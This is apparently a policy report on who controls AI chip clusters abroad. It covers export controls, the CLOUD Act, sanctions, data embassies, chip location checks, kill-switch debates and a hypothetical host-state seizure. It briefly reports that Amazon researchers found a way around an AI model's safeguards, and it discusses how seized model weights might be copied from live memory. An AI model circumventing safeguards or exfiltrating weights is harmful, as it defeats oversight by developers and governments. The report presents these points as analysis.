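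Outside evidence is limited. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* gives a first-hand account of a late 2024 visit to a data centre run by G42 and Microsoft, on a trip that the Emirati embassy helped to arrange. Representatives of the two companies told the visitors that the data centre's security matched typical commercial standards in the United States, and the visitors found nothing to contradict this. They were less sure that commercial security in either country would be enough against state-sponsored attackers. G42 now calls its environment a "gold standard", a much stronger claim than its representatives made during the visit, though it may have tightened security since then.

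G42 names no outside auditor for the framework. Microsoft has audit rights over G42, but as an investor and business partner it has commercial reasons to want the arrangement to succeed. G42 promises regulators "structured engagement channels", which could mean anything from an occasional report to a live data feed. Under the published plan, G42 collects the records and appears to choose what to pass on.

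Cryptography would solve only part of this problem. An auditor could use a signed log to check that nobody altered an entry after G42 made it, but would need independent evidence, such as power readings or an unannounced visit, to know that G42 had logged everything. G42's customers have an interest in limiting such checks. For example, an Emirati ministry that chose the company for "sovereign AI" may not want American officials to know when or how heavily it uses the chips.

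The November rule may also reveal some of this information. The July rule exempts G42 from the ordinary licence until at least April 2027, but the new limit on serving Chinese companies applies worldwide. Anyone selling chips to G42 therefore needs evidence about G42's customers and must be able to provide it to BIS. The limit also replaces part of what Washington gave up in July, when the licence conditions on Chinese customers' remote access lapsed.

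### Checking where the chips are

Customer screening cannot detect chips that have left the data centre. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen have openly sold Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to put in the defence package, is meant to make such diversion easier to detect.

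Congress has considered several ways to do this. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular on-site audits or inventories, certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, or electronic location checks. A June 2026 amendment by Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, would first require the Commerce Secretary to assess which mechanisms could reliably show that someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip. The defence bill had not yet passed as of 4 December, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) link the push for stricter controls to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive.

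An electronic check of a chip's location relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device cannot answer for it. At the speed of signals in fibre, a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds has come from at most 400 kilometres away. Slow equipment can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip moved from Abu Dhabi to Beijing, nearly 6,000 kilometres away, would need at least about 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi over fibre.

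According to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), developers have already demonstrated such location checks on H100s. The method is too coarse to separate some neighbouring countries, since Singapore lies within 30 kilometres of the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It needs a connection to the outside world, so chips in a sealed government cloud would require inspections instead. It also does not reveal who is using the chips, so INF Tech's could pass every check in Indonesia while a team in Shanghai ran jobs on them.

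Opponents fear that a location function would add a security weakness, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that it could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch or geofencing, a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This answers the fear of a remote switch better than the fear of a software flaw, since attackers can probe any program that replies to outside messages. However, a program that only signs a reply can be small, which makes it easier to test.

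Though the law does not yet require it, Nvidia makes companies join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system if they want to remain official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. This gives Nvidia a view of clusters it neither owns nor operates.

The hypothetical cluster might use the certificate instead, because its operator is American. The cloud company could certify from its control plane that 50,000 chips were online. But the 2025 draft would have required "continuous and sufficiently secure control", and the local firm owns the chips and has technicians in the building. If a rack went offline, the cloud company would know within minutes, but it would need someone on site to confirm whether the rack was being repaired or had been taken away.

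## Which governments can give binding orders

The US government and the host government can both give orders about a missing rack of chips, and each has a basis in international law for doing so. The cloud company would certify to the US government that 50,000 chips are online, but the technician who checks the rack works under the host state's law.

### Territory and nationality

Under the territorial principle, a state can make rules for conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson and colleagues take both principles from a standard summary of American foreign relations law. They call operators "jurisdictional hooks" because an operator's home state can use the operator to claim authority over a data centre abroad.

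In the hypothetical cluster, the host state can claim jurisdiction over the building, the local firm and whatever the cloud company does on site. The United States can claim jurisdiction over the cloud company, the lab, the chip vendor and any American engineer who works there. Neither claim ranks above the other, so both countries' rules can apply to a single act, such as suspending a tenant.

A state may legislate for its companies abroad, but its police may not act in another country without that country's permission. American criminal investigations abroad need at least the acquiescence of the host authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2006). The same applies to export controls. BIS's export control officer in the UAE works with the Emirati authorities, according to the Federal Register. The US government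 can act without the host's help when the person it is ordering has something to lose in the United States.

If the cloud company runs the cluster through a local subsidiary, the host state can treat the subsidiary as a domestic company, while the US government gives its orders to the parent company.

### American orders for data

The CLOUD Act, the main American law on data held abroad, grew out of a dispute over email. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for messages that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled in its favour. Congress passed the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

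The US CLOUD Act obliges a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*). Investigators still need a warrant, subpoena or court order, so the Act does not let an agency search a cluster at will.

Some American courts define "control" as a legal right to obtain data, and others as the practical ability to obtain it. The cloud company in the hypothetical cluster stores its tenants' files itself, so it would probably have to produce them under either test. The difference matters more for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, whose German subsidiaries and staffing rules are meant to keep customers' data out of Amazon's reach. An American judge applying the practical test would have to decide how well those barriers work.

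In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that data French public bodies had entrusted to Microsoft would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened. His answer reflected Microsoft's legal exposure, and any other American cloud company would have had to say the same.

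The Act also covers foreign providers if American courts have jurisdiction over them. G42's cloud company, Core42, has a site in New York, so it could receive an order under the Act even if G42 remains an Emirati company.

### Sanctions

A sanctions order can bar a company from all dealings with a customer. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the US president can declare a national emergency and ban dealings with particular people, companies or parts of a foreign economy. The ban binds "US persons": American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

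Most American sanctions programmes do not directly bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, though those on Iran and Cuba do. Under the other programmes, an American parent still may not approve or assist a deal that it could not make itself. A subsidiary that depends on its parent's engineers and software would therefore find it hard to keep serving a sanctioned customer.

The United States already applies sanctions to some cloud-based services through its Russia programme, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites. The article also notes that IEEPA does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials". Nobody yet knows whether a court would treat an AI model's answers as such materials.

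If the United States sanctioned a ministry that rents chips in the hypothetical cluster, the cloud company would have to close the ministry's account, much as Microsoft cut off the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. American engineers who defied the order would risk more than local ones, as with AWS's staff in Brandenburg, but the United States could retaliate by sanctioning the local firm too.

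### What export law can do after delivery

American export rules apply to the goods themselves, so an advanced Nvidia chip remains subject to them wherever it goes and whoever owns it. Other governments need not accept this claim of jurisdiction.

A licence can bind several companies. BIS's *Issuance of licenses* requires the applicant to tell the other parties which conditions apply to them, so the local firm may have duties under a licence that the chip vendor obtained. BIS can also use conditions to limit who rents the chips. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically done this, although licences for data centres in the UAE did restrict Chinese customers' remote access.

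Revoking a licence mainly stops future shipments. If 40,000 of the hypothetical cluster's 50,000 chips had already arrived, revocation would block the other 10,000. The local firm would have obtained the first 40,000 lawfully, so BIS would need another legal basis to act against the firm.

Under the export regulations, licence conditions lapse when the goods become eligible to go to the same recipient without a licence, as happened for approved buyers in the UAE in July 2026. Earlier violations remain punishable, as does any breach of the regulations themselves. Since December 2014, BIS has generally left the ban on unauthorised re-export out of its licences because the regulations already contain it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. In the UAE rule, BIS warned that approval does not override its restrictions on particular uses and users.

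| Limit on chips already in the cluster | Where it comes from | When the owner no longer needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures, reports and customer limits specific to this sale | The licence | Ends |
| Use only as the application described | The licence | Ends, within the terms of the exemption |
| No transfer to a buyer that needs a licence | The regulations | Continues |
| No prohibited uses or users, including large unlicensed rentals to Chinese companies | The regulations | Continues |

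When an owner is exempt, the US government mainly loses information. The owner still cannot legally send its chips to China, but it no longer has to file the reports that might reveal that it had done so.

A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $5.2 billion for the hypothetical cluster's $2.6 billion of servers and network equipment. The US government could collect such a fine from the chip vendor or the cloud company, but probably not from a local firm with no American assets. The government could refuse that firm new chips and, after a violation, forbid others to service the chips it already has.

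### Two AI models withdrawn in June 2026

Until 12 June 2026, the US government had applied export controls to AI almost entirely through chips. That evening, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners.

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington, or 1:21 am on Saturday in Abu Dhabi. It covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

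Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters before to block chip sales to China, because they take effect without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order was unprecedented in its breadth, as it applied to foreigners everywhere.

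The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

It is also unclear whether the order was lawful. A customer abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had defined "release" as revealing the technology itself. Commerce could argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as releasing its source code, even though an expert could partly reconstruct that code. A company challenged the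 order in a Washington court on 23 June.

Commerce first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let a list of American companies and government agencies, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to future models for testing. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tied the decision to Anthropic's security commitments.

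Users abroad lost Anthropic's newest models for less than three weeks, but they had no say in the decision and almost no warning. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and warns that companies outside the United States could lose tools they depend on. The best protection would be a copy of the model's weights on machines the user can run alone, but developers of the strongest American models rarely allow that.

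The order would have been easier to justify for a model running on a cluster abroad, because the developer must first send the weights there. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. No category on the American control list currently covers them, but a letter could impose a licence requirement on one company overnight. If the lab in the hypothetical cluster received such a letter, it might have to stop using the model on its 33,000 chips, even though the letter would mention neither the chips nor the site.

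Washington has kept this option open. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models, so it was unclear whether developers could share them with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

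### What the host state can order

The host state can send police to the site. Most states can also order companies on their territory to hand over data, and some can require changes to the service. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, ministers can make a provider maintain the technical means to give the authorities access. After Britain reportedly demanded access to encrypted backups in early 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers. An AI operator could also respond to an order by withdrawing a service, but customers who need the service would lose it.

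An order also has to reach someone who can carry it out, and the engineers with the access credentials may work abroad. Some governments make foreign companies keep a responsible person in the country. India, for example, requires large social media companies to appoint a resident compliance officer who can be prosecuted. A host state could require the same of a cluster's operator.

A government can impose such a demand through licensing. Malaysia has required licences for cloud services since 2022. A regulator can pressure an operator by threatening to withhold or withdraw its licence, without touching any machines, but carrying out the threat risks losing the service.

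Security and privacy laws can forbid a company to obey another state's orders. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A European Union regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba. An operator can cite such laws in a foreign court, but they do not bind that court, and the operator may be penalized whichever state it obeys.

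In an emergency, many governments can requisition private property, which means taking over its use, normally for payment, without becoming its owner. Some can also requisition workers, as France did in October 2022 when it ordered striking staff at an ExxonMobil fuel depot in Normandy back to work. A host state with similar powers could order a cluster's power and cooling technicians to keep working.

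### Data embassies

A host state can also promise not to use these powers. In a data embassy, the host agrees that another state's law will govern data stored on its soil, and it limits its own right to enter the site or seize what is there.

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first agreement of this kind in 2017. Much of Estonia's administration is digital, and it wanted copies of essential state registers to survive an invasion or a cyberattack at home. It placed them on its own servers in a data centre run by the Luxembourg state. The two governments made a separate treaty because diplomatic law was written for ordinary embassies. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian rooms without permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search, requisition and seizure.

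Estonia still depends on Luxembourg for the building and the electricity. Immunity from seizure does not by itself oblige anyone to keep the power on, so the agreement would have to require that too. The risk is modest for backup copies, because Estonia normally has the originals. It would be larger for a government that rented AI chips abroad and had no others.

Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer data embassies commercially. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three kinds of hub. A *private hub* would be for a foreign government's own use, under a treaty with Saudi Arabia. An *extended hub* would let a company operate under a foreign state's law, by agreement between that state and Saudi Arabia. A *virtual hub* would let an ordinary provider host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts could issue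 orders about that data with help from Saudi courts. The public consultation closed in May 2025, but the law was still a draft at the end of that year, so it gave customers no rights.

In January 2026, G42 announced a similar arrangement called Digital Embassies (G42, 2026). Two governments would agree in advance whose law governs the data and systems. Core42 would then apply the chosen state's rules on access, security and audits through a system of controls called Greenshield, wherever the machines were. The announcement did not name any government that had signed up.

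An agreement between two governments does not bind a third. An American court could still order Core42 to produce a customer's data. It could also order this of Microsoft, whose cloud services G42 plans to use for some of this work.

### A warrant for a tenant's data

Suppose American prosecutors suspect that a local company is secretly running large jobs for a Chinese client on the hypothetical cluster. A US court issues a warrant requiring the cloud company to hand over the tenant's files and logs. The host state's security law forbids sending data stored in the country to a foreign authority without a minister's permission, and the minister refuses.

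The cloud company can ask the American court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to object when a foreign customer's data is protected by the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act, such as Britain or Australia. The host state in this example has no such agreement, so the company must instead ask the judge to weigh the foreign law against the importance of the evidence and the chance of getting it with the host's cooperation. American judges often order companies to produce the data despite the foreign law.

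If the judge upholds the warrant, the cloud company's engineers can copy the files over the network without anyone entering the site. The court may also forbid the company to tell the tenant. Israel's Nimbus contract reportedly included a coded signal to alert the government in a similar situation.

If the cloud company refused to comply with the warrant, it could be fined for contempt in the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its assets. If it complied, it could be fined in the host state and lose its operating contract, and its local employees might be charged. The company will probably comply unless it has staff in the host state who could go to prison.

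If the tenant alone holds the encryption keys, the cloud company can supply only unreadable files and its usage records, which would not identify the Chinese client. Prosecutors would then need the host state's help, as they would to seize the servers.

The host state can make later warrants less useful by requiring tenants to keep their encryption keys in the country, or by requiring a local operator to take over when the cloud company's contract ends. An American court would have little power over a local operator with no business in the United States, although the operator might still need American chips.

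## Seizure by the host and cut-off by the supplier

A host state that cannot get what it wants through orders and licences can take over the cluster by force and use it against the supplier's wishes. The operator and its suppliers can respond by withdrawing the software, parts and skills the machines depend on, which makes the cluster less useful to the host.

### The first weeks after a seizure

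Suppose that the host state's police enter the hypothetical cluster and expel the cloud company's staff. The company's engineers abroad would notice within minutes. While the fibre link still worked, they could close every account, switch off the servers through the management controllers and delete any encryption keys they held. The police would therefore want to cut the fibre first, but that would also shut out the tenants, who log in over the same link.

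By morning the state would control the building, the power and cooling equipment, the technicians who run it, 50,000 chips and any spare parts stored there. The state-backed local firm already owns the chips, so the state would mainly gain the use of the 33,000 that the American lab rents. It would lack the cloud company's passwords, but its technicians could reset the servers' controllers within days.

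Whether the state also got the lab's models would depend on how the lab had protected them. The state could not use encrypted files, but it might read a model's weights from an ordinary chip's memory while the model was in use. The weights in memory are lost when the power goes off, so the state would have to keep the servers running and find specialists who could copy the memory of a live machine. A copy would never wear out, and the state could run it on any suitable chips. Confidential computing would lower this risk, and the lab could also keep its best models off the site.

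Running the cluster again would take engineers as well as passwords. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at the Chinese company ByteDance. Software faults accounted for 46% of the tickets, hardware for 41%, and the building or its environment for 13%. The local firm's technicians could handle the building and some of the hardware, but the cloud company's engineers had maintained the software.

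Large training jobs need those engineers most. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, nearly as many as the lab rents. It was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. Meta's tools restarted the job so quickly that it lost only 3 to 5% of its computing time. If the host's engineers needed an hour for each restart, it would lose nearly 40%. Inference would be easier for them to run.

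A cut-off would also end the host's access to outside repairs and software updates. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system with about 2,000 AI chips, where repair time depended mainly on when outside firms could service the chips. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required the vendor's help.

### How quickly the chips would fail

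If nobody repairs or replaces anything, the number of working chips falls roughly as

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−rt)

where N₀ is the number at the start, t is the time in years and r is the yearly failure rate.

Tom's Hardware estimated r at 9% from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the job 148 times and faulty GPU memory interrupted it 72 times. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% over a year. At that rate, 50,000 chips would fall to about 38,200 in three years.

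Meta's newer figures give a lower rate, at least for the 32,000-GPU job. Faults in the GPUs themselves, mostly in their memory, caused 32% of the job's interruptions. That works out to a failure rate of 3.3% per chip per year, which would leave about 45,300 chips after three years. But Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If GPU faults cause the same share of those failures, the rate is again about 9%.

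These figures count interruptions, and a chip that interrupts a job is not always broken. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. But the figures miss faulty chips that operators remove before a job is interrupted.

A much higher estimate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 30% a year because Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. This is probably too high. At that rate, nearly nine in ten of the original chips would have failed in seven years, but in the data *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, only 4,220 of 19,319 Titan GPUs (22%) had a failure of one of the two main kinds. The 2.8-year average probably leaves out the chips that never failed.

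| Yearly failure rate | Working chips after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (Meta's 32,000-GPU job) | 48,400 | 45,300 | 42,400 |
| 9% (Llama 3) | 45,700 | 38,200 | 31,900 |
| 30% (*GATE*, from Titan) | 37,000 | 20,300 | 11,200 |

Cooling affects how quickly GPUs fail. Titan's cabinets drew in cold air at the bottom, and the GPUs at the top failed sooner. Goedecke writes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95% of the GPUs at the bottom survived for three years. In the hypothetical seizure, the host would keep its cooling technicians, which should help limit failures.

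The formula also treats r as constant, but *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, describes a "bath-tub" pattern in which hardware fails often when new, seldom in mid-life and often again when old. A host that seized a new cluster would lose more chips in the first months than the table shows, and any host would lose more towards the end of the hardware's life.

### Spares, salvaged parts and ageing

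Spare chips would delay the decline. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) projected that large clusters need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. Their paper, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used 855 days of records from an American system with 1,168 GPUs. With 5% extra, or 2,500 spare chips, the hypothetical site could keep 50,000 working for about 18 months at a failure rate of 3.3%, or about six months at 9%.

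Salvaging parts matters more than having spares, because each server has four chips. If technicians switched off a server whenever one of its chips died, only about 33,700 chips would be in use after three years at the 3.3% rate, instead of 45,300. They could recover most of the difference by combining good parts from broken servers, if the vendor's software accepted the rebuilt machines.

The host could also buy used equipment. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100 chips, released in 2018, built entirely from second-hand parts. The cluster ran for a year and could serve a 70-billion-parameter language model at a useful speed. It used far more energy per word than new chips would, so it made economic sense only where electricity was cheap. Many of the countries that want to host AI clusters have cheap electricity.

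Even a chip that never fails loses value as better ones appear. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper on data centres in space, where repairs are also difficult, handles this by adding a rate of obsolescence, g, to the failure rate:

relative capacity = e^(−(r + g)t)

If the work that new chips do per unit of electricity doubles every two years, g is about 0.35. With r at 3.3%, the seized cluster's relative capacity would fall to 32% in three years. Its 45,300 surviving chips would then do as much work as 16,000 new ones that each drew the same power.

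Competitors also build larger clusters. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If that continued for three years, the record would grow about 35-fold. Over the same period, the host would lose a tenth of its chips if 3.3% failed each year.

The assumption about ageing therefore matters most to a host that wants to train leading models. It matters little to a host that only wants to meet the demand from ministries and local firms, which rented 17,000 chips before the seizure, because more than that number would still work after three years even at the 30% failure rate. For that host, the main uncertainty is whether it can find engineers to run the machines.

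### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

In 2022, Western suppliers ended their leases of airliners to Russia, and Russia seized most of the aircraft. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, its airlines were leasing 515 aircraft, worth about $10 billion, from foreign companies, according to Estado de Minas' *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026). European Union and British sanctions required the owners to end the leases (Quadrant Chambers, 2025), and the owners sent termination notices. In March the Russian government allowed the airlines to keep the aircraft and register them in Russia. Owners recovered some that were abroad at the time, but 407 stayed in the country.

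Many of the aircraft were still flying in late 2026, nearly five years later, without support from their makers. The Russian transport ministry has drafted a third extension of the scheme that lets airlines not return them, to the end of 2028, according to UA.News' *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing*.

The cut-off has slowly worn down Russia's fleet. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Санкційний лізинг* reports that the largest Russian airlines had 130 idle aircraft, or 19.3% of their fleets, when up to 10% is normal in the high season. That share includes Russian-built aircraft, so it is only a rough measure of the cut-off's effect. Incidents involving Russian airlines' aircraft rose about fourfold in 2025. By 2030 Russia must retire 109 foreign aircraft that it cannot maintain properly.

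Russia has also struggled to build substitutes. UA.News reports that the country has halved its production plans for the Tu-214, an airliner meant to replace the Boeings and Airbuses.

A host could probably let a cluster deteriorate further than an airline can let its fleet. Airlines have to ground aircraft they cannot repair because a worn part can cause a crash, whereas a computing job can restart without a failed chip. The owner of a disputed aircraft can also ask a court to seize it when it lands abroad, but a cluster stays in the host country.

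But aircraft stay useful for decades. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip when Russia kept the aircraft, had lost 84% of its launch price by March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues. If Russia had seized a cluster of A100s instead, it would now have a large supply of chips several generations behind the newest.

### Compensation for the owners

Mondaq's *Double Trouble?* explains that the aircraft owners turned to two sets of insurance policies. The airlines had insured the aircraft with Russian companies, which passed most of the risk to reinsurers, largely in London, and the owners could claim directly against those reinsurers. The owners also had their own policies, which were to pay if the airlines' policies did not. Neither set of insurers agreed to pay, so the owners sued both in England.

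The case on the owners' own policies concerned 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for $4.7 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the policies covered the aircraft as war losses. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, won just over $1 billion. It had sought about $2 billion under a broader all-risks clause, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Atlas Magazine's *Leasing companies win lawsuit over aircraft stranded in Russia* (2025) puts AerCap's total insurance recoveries, including earlier payments, at nearly $2.5 billion.

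Money also came from the Russian side. Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026), citing a Russian insurer, reports that foreign owners settled their claims on 204 aircraft between 2022 and 2025, including 145 in 2023, nine in 2024 and 50 in 2025. The airlines removed the claims on about half of the aircraft they had kept.

The London ruling is not final. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed several insurers to challenge it, including on whether the owners had lost the aircraft. The judge had assessed the loss as of 10 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026), the insurers argue that he should have used a later date and a stricter test, under which an owner has lost an aircraft only if it has no more than a "mere chance" of getting it back.

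The West's own sanctions delayed some payments. Two Russian airlines had backed their leases with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if its customer does not. UniCredit, the bank that had confirmed these letters, refused to pay the owners about $69 million because it read British sanctions as forbidding payment. It did not receive licences to pay until October 2022. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court agreed that the sanctions had barred payment until then, according to Solicitors Journal's *UniCredit v Constitution Aircraft Leasing*.

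In the hypothetical cluster, the local firm owns the chips, so a seizure would leave no foreign chip owner to compensate. The cloud company would lose its contract, and the lab would lose capacity that it could not easily rent elsewhere. International law generally requires a state to compensate foreigners whose property it takes, and many investment treaties let them seek arbitration. The lab and the cloud company might still have trouble proving what a lost contract was worth and collecting compensation.

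If a foreign finance company owned the chips, it would be in a similar position to AerCap, with up to $2.6 billion at stake. It would want to know before any seizure whether its policy covered confiscation and up to what amount, since AerCap's award depended on which clause applied. AerCap won its case more than three years after the invasion. After a delay that long, seized chips would have lost most of their value even if the host returned them.

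### Switching chips off from a distance

The owners of the aircraft could not ground them remotely. Whether a chip vendor could switch off a seized cluster became a public dispute in July 2025, when China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. It demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

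Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reports that he called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have had access to the keys, but the plan failed after researchers found a flaw and buyers stayed away.

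Outsiders cannot easily check Nvidia's denial because Nvidia's firmware is closed. China's regulator cited American experts and did not publish tests of its own. Nvidia could still write firmware that restricts the chips, but a host that had just seized a cluster would not install it. If Nvidia's account is right, the 50,000 chips would keep running after a cut-off.

To stop seized chips, a vendor could design them to shut down on receiving a signed command. The police in the hypothetical seizure would defeat this by cutting the fibre. The vendor could instead design chips to work only while they held a signed permit, which it might renew every month. A disconnected cluster would then stop when its permits ran out.

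Supporters of such controls argue that they would make seizure and smuggling pointless. A host would gain little from taking chips that stopped working within a month, so the United States might let companies send more chips abroad. The aircraft dispute gives this argument some support, because Russia still had hundreds of usable aircraft for years after the cut-off.

The main objection is that anyone who stole the vendor's key, or found a security flaw in the mechanism, might be able to switch off other people's chips. Reber points out that Nvidia's chips are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Expiring permits would add another risk, since a fault at the vendor could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong.

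Fear of a remote switch might also lead buyers to choose another supplier. China's reaction to the mere suspicion of one suggests that some buyers take the risk seriously. A host government that wanted "sovereign AI" would have particular reason to refuse a cluster that could run only with Washington's continued goodwill.

Nvidia's post describes the proposals as controls that could disable chips "without user knowledge and consent". A permit written into the sales contract would avoid that criticism, and a vendor could limit it to very large clusters in countries to which chip exports need a licence, so that no hospital depended on it. This would reduce the risk, but an attacker who obtained the key could still stop some of the world's most expensive machines at once.

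The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department could consider remote disabling as part of that study.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

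The host and the supplier can also lose a cluster at the same time, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 showed. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Brookings notes that Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

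Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one zone. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune that when a single data centre is lost, others normally take over its work, but that losing several can leave too little capacity. The strikes damaged two of the three UAE zones at nearly the same time. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, says this simultaneous damage is why the usual backup arrangements failed.

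Repairs went more slowly than Amazon expected. At the end of April it forecast several more months of work and had suspended billing in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September it gave up on restoring Bahrain and one UAE zone, having exhausted every option for recovering what customers had not moved out of Bahrain, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027.

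Amazon can slowly replace buildings and servers, but it cannot recreate data that a customer stored nowhere else. Customers with backups elsewhere could rebuild their services in other regions. An AI lab can also protect its models from a strike by keeping copies in other places, but it would still lose the chips.

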